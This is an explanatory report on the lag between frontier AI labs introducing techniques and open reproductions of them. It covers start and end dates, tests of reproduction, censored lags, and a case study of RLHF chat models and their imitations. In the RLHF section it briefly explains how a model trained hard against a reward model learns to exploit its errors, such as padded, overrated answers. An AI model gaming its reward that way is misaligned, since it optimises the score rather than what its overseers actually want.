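# How long open reproductions of frontier AI techniques take

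## What is being measured, and why techniques differ from models

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regularly give their AI models new abilities, such as holding a conversation, reading a photograph or operating a computer. Other groups, including rival companies, universities and volunteers, then try to build the same ability in a form that anyone can download and run. The lag is the number of days from when outsiders could first use the technique in a leading company's product to when someone first passes a stated test for reproducing it.

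Here, a technique is a way of training, equipping or running a model that gives it a new kind of ability. GPT-4 is a model, while function calling, which lets a model write requests for other software to carry out, is a technique that many models now have. People often confuse the two when they ask how far "open AI" trails the leading companies, but the lag for models and the lag for techniques can differ by months.

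### How a language model is built

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another. What the network learns is stored in these weights.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network is trained to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the internet. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting base model can write fluently about almost anything, but it mostly just continues the text it receives, so it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

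Post-training makes the base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer or on an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a math problem is correct.

The model still only produces text. To let it search the web, another program has to detect a search request in that text, run the search, add the results to the model's input and start the model again. That program is part of the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. A finished product combines models and scaffold. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that puts several models behind a chat window with web access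 and content filters.

The table places seven techniques, all of them standard in leading products by 2025, at the stage where they mainly act.

| Technique | What it adds | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Chat tuned with human feedback | Answers questions and follows instructions | Post-training |
| Function calling | Writes requests that other software can execute | Post-training, plus a scaffold to execute them |
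| Long context windows | Takes in very long documents at once | Network design and a late stage of pretraining |
| Image and audio input | Accepts pictures and sound as well as text | Extra network parts, with training during or after pretraining |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | Works through a problem at length before answering | Post-training |
| Computer use | Reads the screen, clicks and types | Post-training, plus a scaffold |
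| Deep-research agents | Search the web over many steps and write a report | Scaffold, often with post-training |

The stage matters because the stages differ so much in cost. Few developers publish a breakdown, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Pretraining and two short stages at its end took about 47 of those days. The second short stage took about a day and extended the text the model can handle from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. Post-training took the remaining nine days, including about five for reinforcement learning. The team added function calling to a sibling model, Olmo 3 Instruct, by including examples of it in the fine-tuning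 data.

A group that can start from somebody else's base model avoids most of the development cost. If the technique is implemented mainly in the scaffold, the group may not need to train anything, and a few programmers can build a working version on top of the existing model. This is the main reason to expect techniques to spread faster than models do.

One limit of this argument is that Ettinger and colleagues count only the time needed to apply a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models. They say the research could have lengthened the timeline substantially. A group imitating a closed product often has to redo some of that research because the company doesn't publish its recipe. Post-training can also take weeks. The same team later ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips to get a better reasoning model.

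Distillation, which trains a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, offers a way around some of this. Bengio and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which fine-tuned its V3 model on reasoning written by its R1 model, reportedly for about $10,000, excluding pretraining. Distillation complicates any measurement of lag because the weaker model may show the new ability within days while its developers remain unable to produce that ability without the stronger model.

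### Closed, open-weight and fully open releases

The word "open" covers several kinds of release, and each lets an outsider do different things.

Outsiders use a closed model by sending requests to the developer's servers through an app or a programming interface. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model, but the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor use, change the model or withdraw it.

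Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A hospital can then run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to a vendor, and a company can fine-tune it for legal drafting or a minority language. Users can also strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The weights alone are not enough to rebuild the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that reproducing a model from scratch takes the training code and the data, and that most "open" releases leave out at least one. The G7 digital ministers (2026) separate "open weights," whose license places no restrictions on use, from "weights available," whose license may rule out commercial use or certain countries. Both count as open-weight releases for timing purposes.

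A fully open release adds the training data and training code, which affects what researchers can study. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training changes the way models use what they have already learned. It compares the base and finished versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, which are open-weight. For OLMo and Apertus, which are fully open, it can follow the change step by step because the developers published the weights after each stage of post-training. Ettinger and colleagues argue that openness also matters for research on reinforcement learning. If outsiders don't know what a base model was pretrained on, they can't rule out that the data included the test questions, which makes a higher score after reinforcement learning hard to interpret.

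How common is full openness? The usual yardstick is the Open Source AI Definition of the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. It asks for the weights, the complete training code, and information about the data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system." Data that the developer cannot legally share may stay private, but the developer must still describe where it came from and how it was selected and filtered. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases with that standard, and none of them ships the data recipe. (Mozilla's page prints the ten points of the older software definition next to this finding. Those points do not mention training data. The requirement comes from the AI definition.)

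The result also holds for another organization's choice of models. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, sorts 40 downloadable models into the G7's categories. Half are "open weights" and half are "weights available." None meets the criteria for the two higher categories, which require the full training code.

Fully open models exist. The European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) launched to grade models on 15 features of openness, ranked Apertus, OLMo and SmolLM near the top in August 2026. RedMonk left OLMo out of its sample because it considered OLMo not particularly competitive with the models it included. The prominent open releases are open-weight, while the fully open ones are mostly smaller or weaker. A technique can run on thousands of private computers long before anyone outside the original company can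 repeat the training that produced it.

Most people only want to run a model, and for many purposes the weights are enough. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) grants that weights alone have immediate value because they free the adopter from any one vendor, but it objects that users without the data and code inherit design decisions they cannot inspect. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, so a few developers' decisions affect many users.

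### The lag of a technique and the gap between models

How long a technique takes to appear in open form is a separate question from how far the best open model trails the best closed one. The two answers can be far apart, as a hypothetical case shows.

In a hypothetical example, a company gives its chatbot a feature on March 1 that searches the web for half an hour and writes a report. On March 22, volunteers publish a scaffold that does the same kind of job with an open-weight model. The technique took three weeks to spread, but the volunteers' model is only about as capable as the closed models of the previous September, and its reports are correspondingly worse. The scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so the model is still six months behind, as it was before the volunteers started. Analysts can therefore correctly report either a three-week lag for the technique or a six-month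 gap for the model.

Open-weight models can now take in a million tokens, as the leading closed models do, so in that sense long context windows have spread. But Mozilla reports a large gap on a test of retrieving several facts hidden in a million tokens of text. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

An open model may match a closed one on written tests but be unable to accept audio. The general gap between them would then look small, even though the lag for audio input was still growing. A single estimate for whole models, such as Mozilla's September 2026 figure of about four months, therefore cannot be used as the lag for any particular technique.

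A technique's lag depends on whether the test is working code, downloadable weights, an equal score or a recipe that others can repeat. If the test is an equal score, the lag also reflects the general gap between open and frontier models, since a weaker model will usually do worse with the same technique. A slow score match therefore does not prove that the technique itself was hard to copy.

### Who uses the figures

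Developers choosing a model want to know whether to pay for a closed one now or wait for an open one. Many switch quickly. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models, found that capable new open models can win a significant share of use within weeks. For these users, when a good enough open-weight version comes out matters more than when a perfect copy does.

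A company that has just introduced a technique benefits from a longer lag, since the lag is roughly how long it can sell something nobody can get for free. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that the shares of open and closed models in one marketplace move with their relative prices and capabilities, which suggests that the two compete. If so, a crude imitation may take few of the company's sales, and the company keeps its advantage until the open version is good enough at its price.

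Officials who ask whether withholding a model gives them time to prepare for its misuse can easily read too much into a lag. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how a restriction affects sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders, who may each eventually find a substitute for the withheld model. In its analysis, restriction gives the attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than the defenders do. That alone does not make release the better policy, because release also helps casual misusers who would never have found a substitute. But officials need to know how long restriction delays each group, and a release date doesn't show this.

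Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Moonshot first offered it on its own servers on July 16, 2026, and published the weights eleven days later. Its instructions recommend running the model on at least 64 specialized chips. A well-funded organization could start at once, while a small hospital might have to wait for a smaller version or cheaper hardware.

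### An early measurement: the copying of GPT-3

The earliest systematic attempt to time reproductions is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote in 2022. It covers a whole model, GPT-3, and measures from OpenAI's May 2020 paper describing it. Cottier required a replication to use the same architecture, be trained from scratch, and score within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks, a threshold Cottier called "somewhat arbitrary." According to *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, Cottier found candidates by filtering a database for language models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and asking practitioners about other attempts, then studied nine models in detail. A better model, DeepMind's Gopher, arrived after seven months. The first successful deliberate replication, Meta's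 OPT-175B, took 23 months and only just passed, with scores about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. The main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the right experience. This is consistent with GPT-3's abilities coming almost entirely from pretraining, a stage that people reproducing later techniques can often skip. OPT-175B's date is when outside researchers could apply for the weights, whereas Gopher's is December 2020, the date DeepMind's own paper gives for the model. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself and published that paper a year later, so Gopher's interval would have been twelve months longer if Cottier had counted to publication.

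## Choosing the start date and the test of reproduction

Both ends of every lag involve choices like the one between Gopher's two dates. Anyone who makes them after looking at the candidates can arrive at almost any figure, so the steps need a fixed order:

1. Define the technique narrowly.
2. Fix the introduction date.
3. Choose the test that a reproduction has to pass.
4. Find the first release that passes it.
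5. Check the date of that release on the developer's own page.
6. Record what remains unknown, as a range of dates where possible.

As a hypothetical example of what "narrowly" means, suppose a company's assistant can now repair spreadsheets. Defining the technique as "AI for spreadsheets" is too broad, because software has suggested formulas for years and the technique would seem to predate the product. "The company's spreadsheet agent" is too narrow, since only the company can supply it. A workable definition specifies the input, the output and what the system must do on its own. Here, the system receives a workbook with an unknown number of broken formulas, finds them without being pointed to the cells, and returns a corrected file.

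### When the clock starts

The history of GPT-4 illustrates all the usual candidates for a start date.

| Possible start | Date for GPT-4 | Distance from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | August 2022 | 195 to 225 days before |
| Limited preview | About February 7, 2023 | 35 days before |
| Announcement and first paper | March 14, 2023 | 0 |
| General access for developers | July 6, 2023 | 114 days after |

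If someone had released an open model as good as GPT-4 on May 1, 2023 (nobody did), the lag would have been about 266 days from the end of training, 83 days from the preview, 48 days from the announcement and minus 66 days from general access.

That last figure relies on *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. It puts the end of training 218 days before release, which implies August 8, 2022. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives only the month, so the true interval could be anything from 195 to 225 days, and the entry should give that range. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a patient knows only the week of infection. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns against filling in the midpoint because it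 can bias the results.

Lags should be counted from the end of training if the question is how long a company has had an ability that nobody else has. The choice of start date can also affect a trend. If leading companies spend longer on safety testing than their imitators do, lags counted from release will look short even though the imitators are no faster. Cloutier and colleagues consider this objection to their finding that open models now catch up sooner. They answer that long delays before release are not new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while Anthropic released Fable, a model related to Mythos, about 114 days after Mythos finished training, if that was in mid-February 2026.

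Training dates are often uncertain. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had a Mythos Preview from February 24, but that it may not have been the version Anthropic launched on April 7. Outsiders also don't know when other companies' models became available internally, so scaling01 uses the launch date. It is also unclear what "finished" training means. OpenAI reported spending six months aligning GPT-4 before its release, so August probably marks the end of pretraining. If a technique is used in post-training, OpenAI might not have applied it by then.

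This report measures each lag from the first use by outsiders, which for GPT-4 was the preview of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, GeekWire reported that Microsoft had confirmed the preview had been running on an early version of the model for five weeks. Users could only guess which model they were talking to, but their use counts because they were members of the public using a product. Fortune (2023) described Bing as one of the first introductions to generative AI for many consumers. The experts OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 to look for flaws don't count, because they were testing an unreleased model.

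An announcement is easier to date than a preview, but it can come well before access. When OpenAI announced on March 14 that GPT-4 could read images, only one partner company could use that feature. The date of general access can instead be too late. Developers had to join a waiting list until July 6, when OpenAI opened its programming interface more widely, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023) reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, millions of developers had asked for access since March. July was the date that mattered for a business planning a product, but an imitator could have studied the model for months by then.

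A paper's publication is a natural starting point when researchers publish a method before anyone sells it, and Cottier used it for GPT-3. But in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give details of the architecture, hardware, dataset construction or training method. A paper's date may therefore mark only when a company published its results, and outsiders may still have had to work out the technique.

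### When the clock stops

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) described it that day as an open-weight model, but nobody could download it yet. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered access through the company's own apps and API, and promised the full weights by November 4. Moonshot published them on November 4.

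Until its weights became public, Kimi K3.1 Pro was a closed model whose developer had promised to open it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts to the day the weights were released and finds that the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Counting to October 23, twelve days before the weights were released, would have given 52 days, a noticeable difference when lags are this short.

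News reports are a poor source for the end date. Constantin's article appeared twelve days before the weights, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) a day after them. Even the official download page can mislead. Almost two days before Moonshot published the weights of the earlier Kimi K3, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) already had a page for the model, with a countdown and 230 people waiting. What counts is whether the weight files themselves are there. On Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page, as on other Hugging Face model pages, a tab lists the files and their versions. (Developers can upload files while a page is still private, so an upload date shows only the earliest day the public could have had them.)

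### Four tests of reproduction

Public code counts as a functional version if it does the same kind of task at any quality, even if it calls a closed model to do it. This test shows whether outsiders have understood the idea, which matters most when the technique is mainly in the scaffold. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, conclude that a closed model is enough to prove that something can be done, but is a poor basis for comparing models. The test also has two weaknesses. It counts code that is nearly useless, and if the code depends on a model from the company whose technique it reproduces, that company can disable the reproduction by cutting off access.

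An open-weight version has to do the task with downloadable weights alone. This test matters to a hospital or law firm that can't send its files to a vendor. It sets no minimum quality, and being able to download a model doesn't settle who may use it or for what. The Kimi K3 license, quoted in Willison (2026), requires a company to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it sells the model as a service and its group has revenue above $20 million over twelve months. For a large hosting company, the useful date is the day it signs that agreement.

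A score match requires a model with downloadable weights to equal the score the original had when it was introduced, on the same benchmark and under comparable conditions. Of the four tests, this comes closest to what most people want to know, which is whether the open version is as good as the model that impressed them. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by training on tasks that closely resemble the questions. Cloutier and colleagues note that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose, but that they still prefer Fable for their daily work.

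Comparable conditions are hard to arrange because the original keeps changing. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Both GPT-3.5 versions have since been withdrawn, so nobody can rerun the test on them. A closed product may also add hidden instructions, filters, web search or other tools to the model, and an outsider can't tell how much of the score is due to the model itself. Cloutier and colleagues reduced these problems by using fixed versions of the closed models and running each open model with software and hardware from the time of its release. Where that is impossible, the comparison has to use the score published when the original was introduced, along with whatever the company disclosed about how it got that score.

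An open recipe requires the weights, training data and training code to be public. Passing this test means that the know-how has spread and that researchers can change one part of the recipe and see what happens. A long wait for an open recipe may be weak evidence of difficulty, though, since some of the developers who keep their data recipes private could surely publish them if they wanted to. An early open recipe can also mislead if the training data consists of answers from a closed model, because outsiders can then repeat the distillation but could not have produced that model themselves.

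Requiring an open recipe is the strictest test of openness, but it sets no minimum score. A university may therefore pass it by publishing a complete recipe for a mediocre system, long before any open-weight model matches the original.

### One technique, four lags

The company behind the invented spreadsheet assistant launches it on February 3, 2025, with a score of 62% on a public benchmark of 500 broken workbooks. Volunteers, a startup, a large developer and a university each respond.

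| Date | What appears | Score | Test it passes | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2025 | Volunteers' code that calls a closed model | 41% | Functional version | 7 days |
| April 4, 2025 | The startup's system, using only downloadable weights | 35% | Open-weight version | 60 days (2.0 months) |
| September 12, 2025 | The large developer's open-weight model | 63% | Score match | 221 days (7.3 months) |
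| March 20, 2026 | The university's weights, data and code | 48% | Open recipe | 410 days (13.5 months) |

All four lags are correct, so a journalist could write that the technique took a week to copy, a critic could reply that it took more than a year, and both would be right. The score match would still count even if the company's own product scored 78% by September 2025, because the target is the score at the introduction.

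Whether a score counts as a match also depends on how large a shortfall the rule allows. With 500 workbooks, chance alone can easily move a score near 62% by two points. If another open-weight model had scored 60% on June 5, 2025, a rule allowing a two-point shortfall would reduce the lag from 221 days to 122. Allowing that shortfall and requiring a full match are both defensible, as long as the person measuring chooses between them before seeing the scores.

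One could also require an open recipe that scores 62%. In this example nobody has published one, so as of December 5, 2026, that lag is 670 days and still growing.

### When open work came first

Sometimes the open version comes before the product, as happened with function calling. If a university publishes weights on June 1 for a model that can repair spreadsheets, and a company first offers the feature on October 1, the lag is minus 122 days. The company is then catching up, or at least selling an idea that was already public.

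Dropping such cases because nobody "reproduced" anything would raise the average lag. For example, if three techniques have lags of minus 120, 60 and 150 days, the average is 30 days. Leaving out the negative lag raises the average to 105 days, and counting it as zero gives 70. Epidemiologists also get negative values when they measure the time from one patient's first symptoms to those of a person they infected, because the second person sometimes falls ill first. Charniga and colleagues advise keeping these values if the data are correct.

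The lag in the GPT-4 example is minus 66 days only because it is counted from general access. An overly broad definition of the technique can also produce a negative lag. The sign can also differ between tests, since open researchers may have had a crude version first and still have needed a year to match the commercial version's score.

### Lags that have not ended

An unfinished lag has a known start and no end yet. Leaving it out seems harmless, since there is no number to enter, but it makes recent techniques look quick to copy. Suppose companies introduce four techniques every January 1, and that outsiders always need 3, 6, 12 and 27 months to reproduce them. Nothing changes from year to year. An analyst who averages only the finished lags on December 1, 2026, gets this:

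| Introduced | Finished lags, in months | Their average | Unfinished lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 3, 6, 12, 27 | 12 months | None |
| January 2025 | 3, 6, 12 | 7 months | One, at least 23 months |
| January 2026 | 3, 6 | 4.5 months | Two, at least 11 months each |

The average falls by more than half, entirely because of the missing rows. Entering the unfinished lags at their minimum length shrinks the fall but doesn't remove it, as the averages become 12, 11 and 7.75 months. A fairer measure is the share of each year's techniques that outsiders had reproduced within six months, which is two out of four every year. Other periods work too, as long as at least that much time has passed for every technique.

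Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, uses more of the information. For each age at which a technique was reproduced, the analyst calculates what fraction of the techniques that reached that age unreproduced were reproduced then. In the 2026 group, one of the four techniques was reproduced at three months and one of the remaining three at six. That leaves half unreproduced, and the estimate stops at eleven months because the observations end there.

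The error can be large in real data. Charniga and colleagues cite an analysis of early Covid-19 cases in which the average time from infection to symptoms was 3.49 days before correcting for cases still in progress and 4.69 days after. The correction raised the estimated quarantine needed to catch 99% of cases from ten days to fourteen.

An analyst who starts from a list of open releases and traces each back to the product it imitates will miss every technique that nobody has reproduced. The lags for those techniques will be absent from the data, not marked as unfinished. Charniga and colleagues recommend starting from the first event and following it forward, which here means listing the introductions before looking for any reproductions.

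### Looking back and looking forward

The same problem arises with whole models. A backward-looking gap is the time since closed models first reached the level of the current best open model. On December 3, 2026, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro leading the open-weight models with 337 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

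A forward-looking gap is how long open models will need to reach where closed models stand now. The best closed model that day, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. No open model had reached that score, so nobody could yet compute this gap. A backward-looking gap can be computed because it is the time between two events that have already happened. Once an open model catches up, the same interval measures both gaps. The 64 days between the release of Fable 5.1 and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were a backward-looking gap on November 4, and were also the forward-looking gap for that level of ability on the day Fable 5.1 came out.

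Any forward-looking figure for today's frontier is therefore a forecast. scaling01 made one in July 2026, using a different index. For the backward-looking gap, scaling01 placed Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, between two OpenAI models released 5.29 and 4.37 months earlier. (Taking the first closed model at or above the open one's score, as Raschka does, gives the shorter figure.) For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models and projected that they would reach Mythos Preview's estimated level eleven months after the Mythos launch, with a 90% range of about nine to fourteen. Extending only Moonshot's trend gave 8.6 months. The spacing between models could make the backward-looking estimate wrong by about a month, whereas the choice of trend changes the forecast by more than two.

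### Checking a headline

These questions help in judging a headline such as "reproduced in 24 hours," a claim once made about a deep-research agent:

- What took 24 hours? It may be the time the team spent working. A team that starts three weeks after the launch and finishes in a day has a lag of 22 days.
- Which model does the work? If the code sends its requests to a closed model, this is a functional version at most.
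- What can an outsider download today? Promised weights and pages with countdowns don't count.
- What did the original and the copy score on the same benchmark? Check that the original's score dates from its launch, and that both systems had the same number of attempts and similar tools.
- Where did the training data come from? If a closed model wrote it, the team may be unable to repeat the feat without that model.
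- Which of the four tests has nobody passed yet? Those lags are still running, and their minimum length belongs next to the 24 hours.

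## Chat models tuned with human feedback: imitation or reproduction?

OpenAI trained its chatbot, ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers after pretraining. In 2023, outsiders who wanted a similar chatbot could repeat that training, which meant getting people to write and rank tens of thousands of answers, or they could train a model to imitate answers ChatGPT had already given. Several of the best-known early projects chose imitation, which cost a few hundred dollars. Their models chatted well enough to impress almost everyone, and it took a careful study to show how far they fell short of ChatGPT.

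### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. They worked in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This set had about 13,000 prompts.
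2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward.
3. The fine-tuned model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

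A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs in which one answer beats another. For each pair, the reward model's loss (the number that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ is the reward for the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is the reward for the other one. The function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. Suppose the preferred answer gets 1.2 and the other gets 0.2. The difference is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the reward model swapped the two scores, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the scores toward the contractor's order.

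The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The reward models did nearly as well, correctly predicting about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had not been trained on.

In the third step, training maximizes the average of

r − β log(p / p₀) + γ log q

Here r is the reward, p is the probability that the model in training assigns to its answer, and p₀ is the probability that the model from the first step assigns to the same answer. The middle term penalizes the model for drifting away from the first-step model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The last term rewards the model for still assigning a high probability, q, to ordinary pretraining text, because Ouyang and colleagues found that the model otherwise got worse at some academic tests.

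The penalty is there because a reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained hard enough against it will learn to exploit them. With β = 0.1 and the last term left out, suppose a sensible answer earns a reward of 1.0 and has become 20 times as likely as at the start. Its penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, which leaves 0.70. A padded answer that the reward model overrates earns 1.5, but training would have to make it 10,000 times as likely, for a penalty of 0.92. That leaves 0.58, so training favors the sensible answer. The penalty isn't always enough. OpenAI (2022) admitted at ChatGPT's launch that the model was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers.

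Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), tuning with human feedback used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, and mostly "unlocks" abilities the base model already had. In principle, anyone with a good base model and enough human judgments could do the same, but in early 2023 few outsiders had either.

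### Two possible start dates

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on January 27, 2022, and published the paper in March. ChatGPT followed on November 30, 2022, the date *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* gives for GPT-3.5. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. Imitators therefore had a published description of the method 244 to 274 days before the product that made them want to copy it. (The range covers every day in March.)

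Customers began using InstructGPT models in a beta test in January 2021, before the paper appeared, but this doesn't count as the first outside use because those early versions had learned only from demonstrations. The models OpenAI made its default in January 2022 still used a "similar but slightly different" method from the one in the paper. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes a later InstructGPT model, davinci-002, as the product of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly scored samples. Its successor, davinci-003, was the one that OpenAI trained with PPO against a reward model. November 30, 2022, is therefore the clearer start date for a chat product tuned with human feedback.

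| Open release | Date | Trained on human preferences? | Days since ChatGPT | Days since the InstructGPT paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | March 13, 2023 | No, on answers from davinci-003 | 103 | 347–377 |
| Vicuna | March 30, 2023 | No, on ChatGPT conversations | 120 | 364–394 |
| OpenAssistant | April 15, 2023 | No, on conversations by volunteers | 136 | 380–410 |
| StableVicuna | April 28, 2023 | Yes, after training on copied answers | 149 | 393–423 |
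| Llama 2-Chat | July 18, 2023 | Yes | 230 | 474–504 |

Counting from the paper more than triples Alpaca's lag and roughly doubles Llama 2-Chat's. Both counts are useful, since the shorter one measures how quickly outsiders responded to a popular product and the longer one measures how long after the method was published an open chat model appeared.

### What the open projects copied

Alpaca's timing depended largely on Meta's release of LLaMA, a family of strong base models. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to approved researchers. Someone leaked them on March 3. Ten days after the leak, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) presented *Alpaca*, a Stanford model fine-tuned from the smallest LLaMA. They named two obstacles to building such a model on an academic budget, a strong base model and good training data, and LLaMA had just removed the first. The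 wait for a base model may well account for most of Alpaca's 103 days.

Taori and colleagues started from 175 instructions and answers written by people and had davinci-003 generate 52,000 more, for less than $500. Fine-tuning took three hours and cost under $100. Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca with davinci-003 without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. No person had ranked answers for Alpaca's training, so human feedback influenced it only through davinci-003, which OpenAI had already tuned with such feedback. The team published the data and recipe that day but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance.

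Alpaca answered single instructions. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), from a group of researchers at Berkeley and other universities, extended the approach to longer conversations by training on about 70,000 that users had shared from ChatGPT, at a cost of around $300. The group had GPT-4 grade answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total came to 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific," but the figure traveled without the warning. (LMSYS has edited the announcement since March 30, so its statement that the weights are out doesn't prove that they were out on the first day.)

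OpenAssistant avoided copying by having volunteers write both sides of the conversations and rank competing replies, which gave the project the raw material for all three steps of RLHF. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages with 461,292 quality ratings. In the release announcement, Stanley (2023) describes models tuned on the volunteers' answers, along with the rankings and a reward model, but lists models tuned with RLHF as future work.

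Stability AI announced StableVicuna two weeks later and presented it as the first large-scale open chatbot trained with RLHF. A Japanese news report, GameMakers' *オープンソースのチャットAI「StableVicuna」がリリース* (2023), gives April 28 as the announcement date. StableVicuna is both an imitation and a reproduction. Its makers first fine-tuned Vicuna, itself a copy, on the OpenAssistant conversations and nearly half a million examples written by OpenAI's models. They then trained a reward model on more than 500,000 human preferences from three public collections and ran PPO against it.

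Llama 2-Chat is the clearest case of a reproduction. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a set of Meta chat models with openly downloadable weights. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) identifies RLHF as a notable difference from the original LLaMA. Meta didn't release its preference data. Arena cites an outside analyst's rough estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on that data, more than ten thousand times what Alpaca cost.

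### How good were the copies?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested the copying approach by fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. The raters judged about 70% of the best copy's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

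But on tests with right and wrong answers, covering general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the copies did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse, however much ChatGPT output they were trained on. One example is Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | Before imitation | After training on general ChatGPT conversations | After training on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions |
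|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. The copies also learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does, which made their output less toxic. In one example, a copy's explanation of a machine-learning algorithm has the same layout as ChatGPT's but is entirely wrong.

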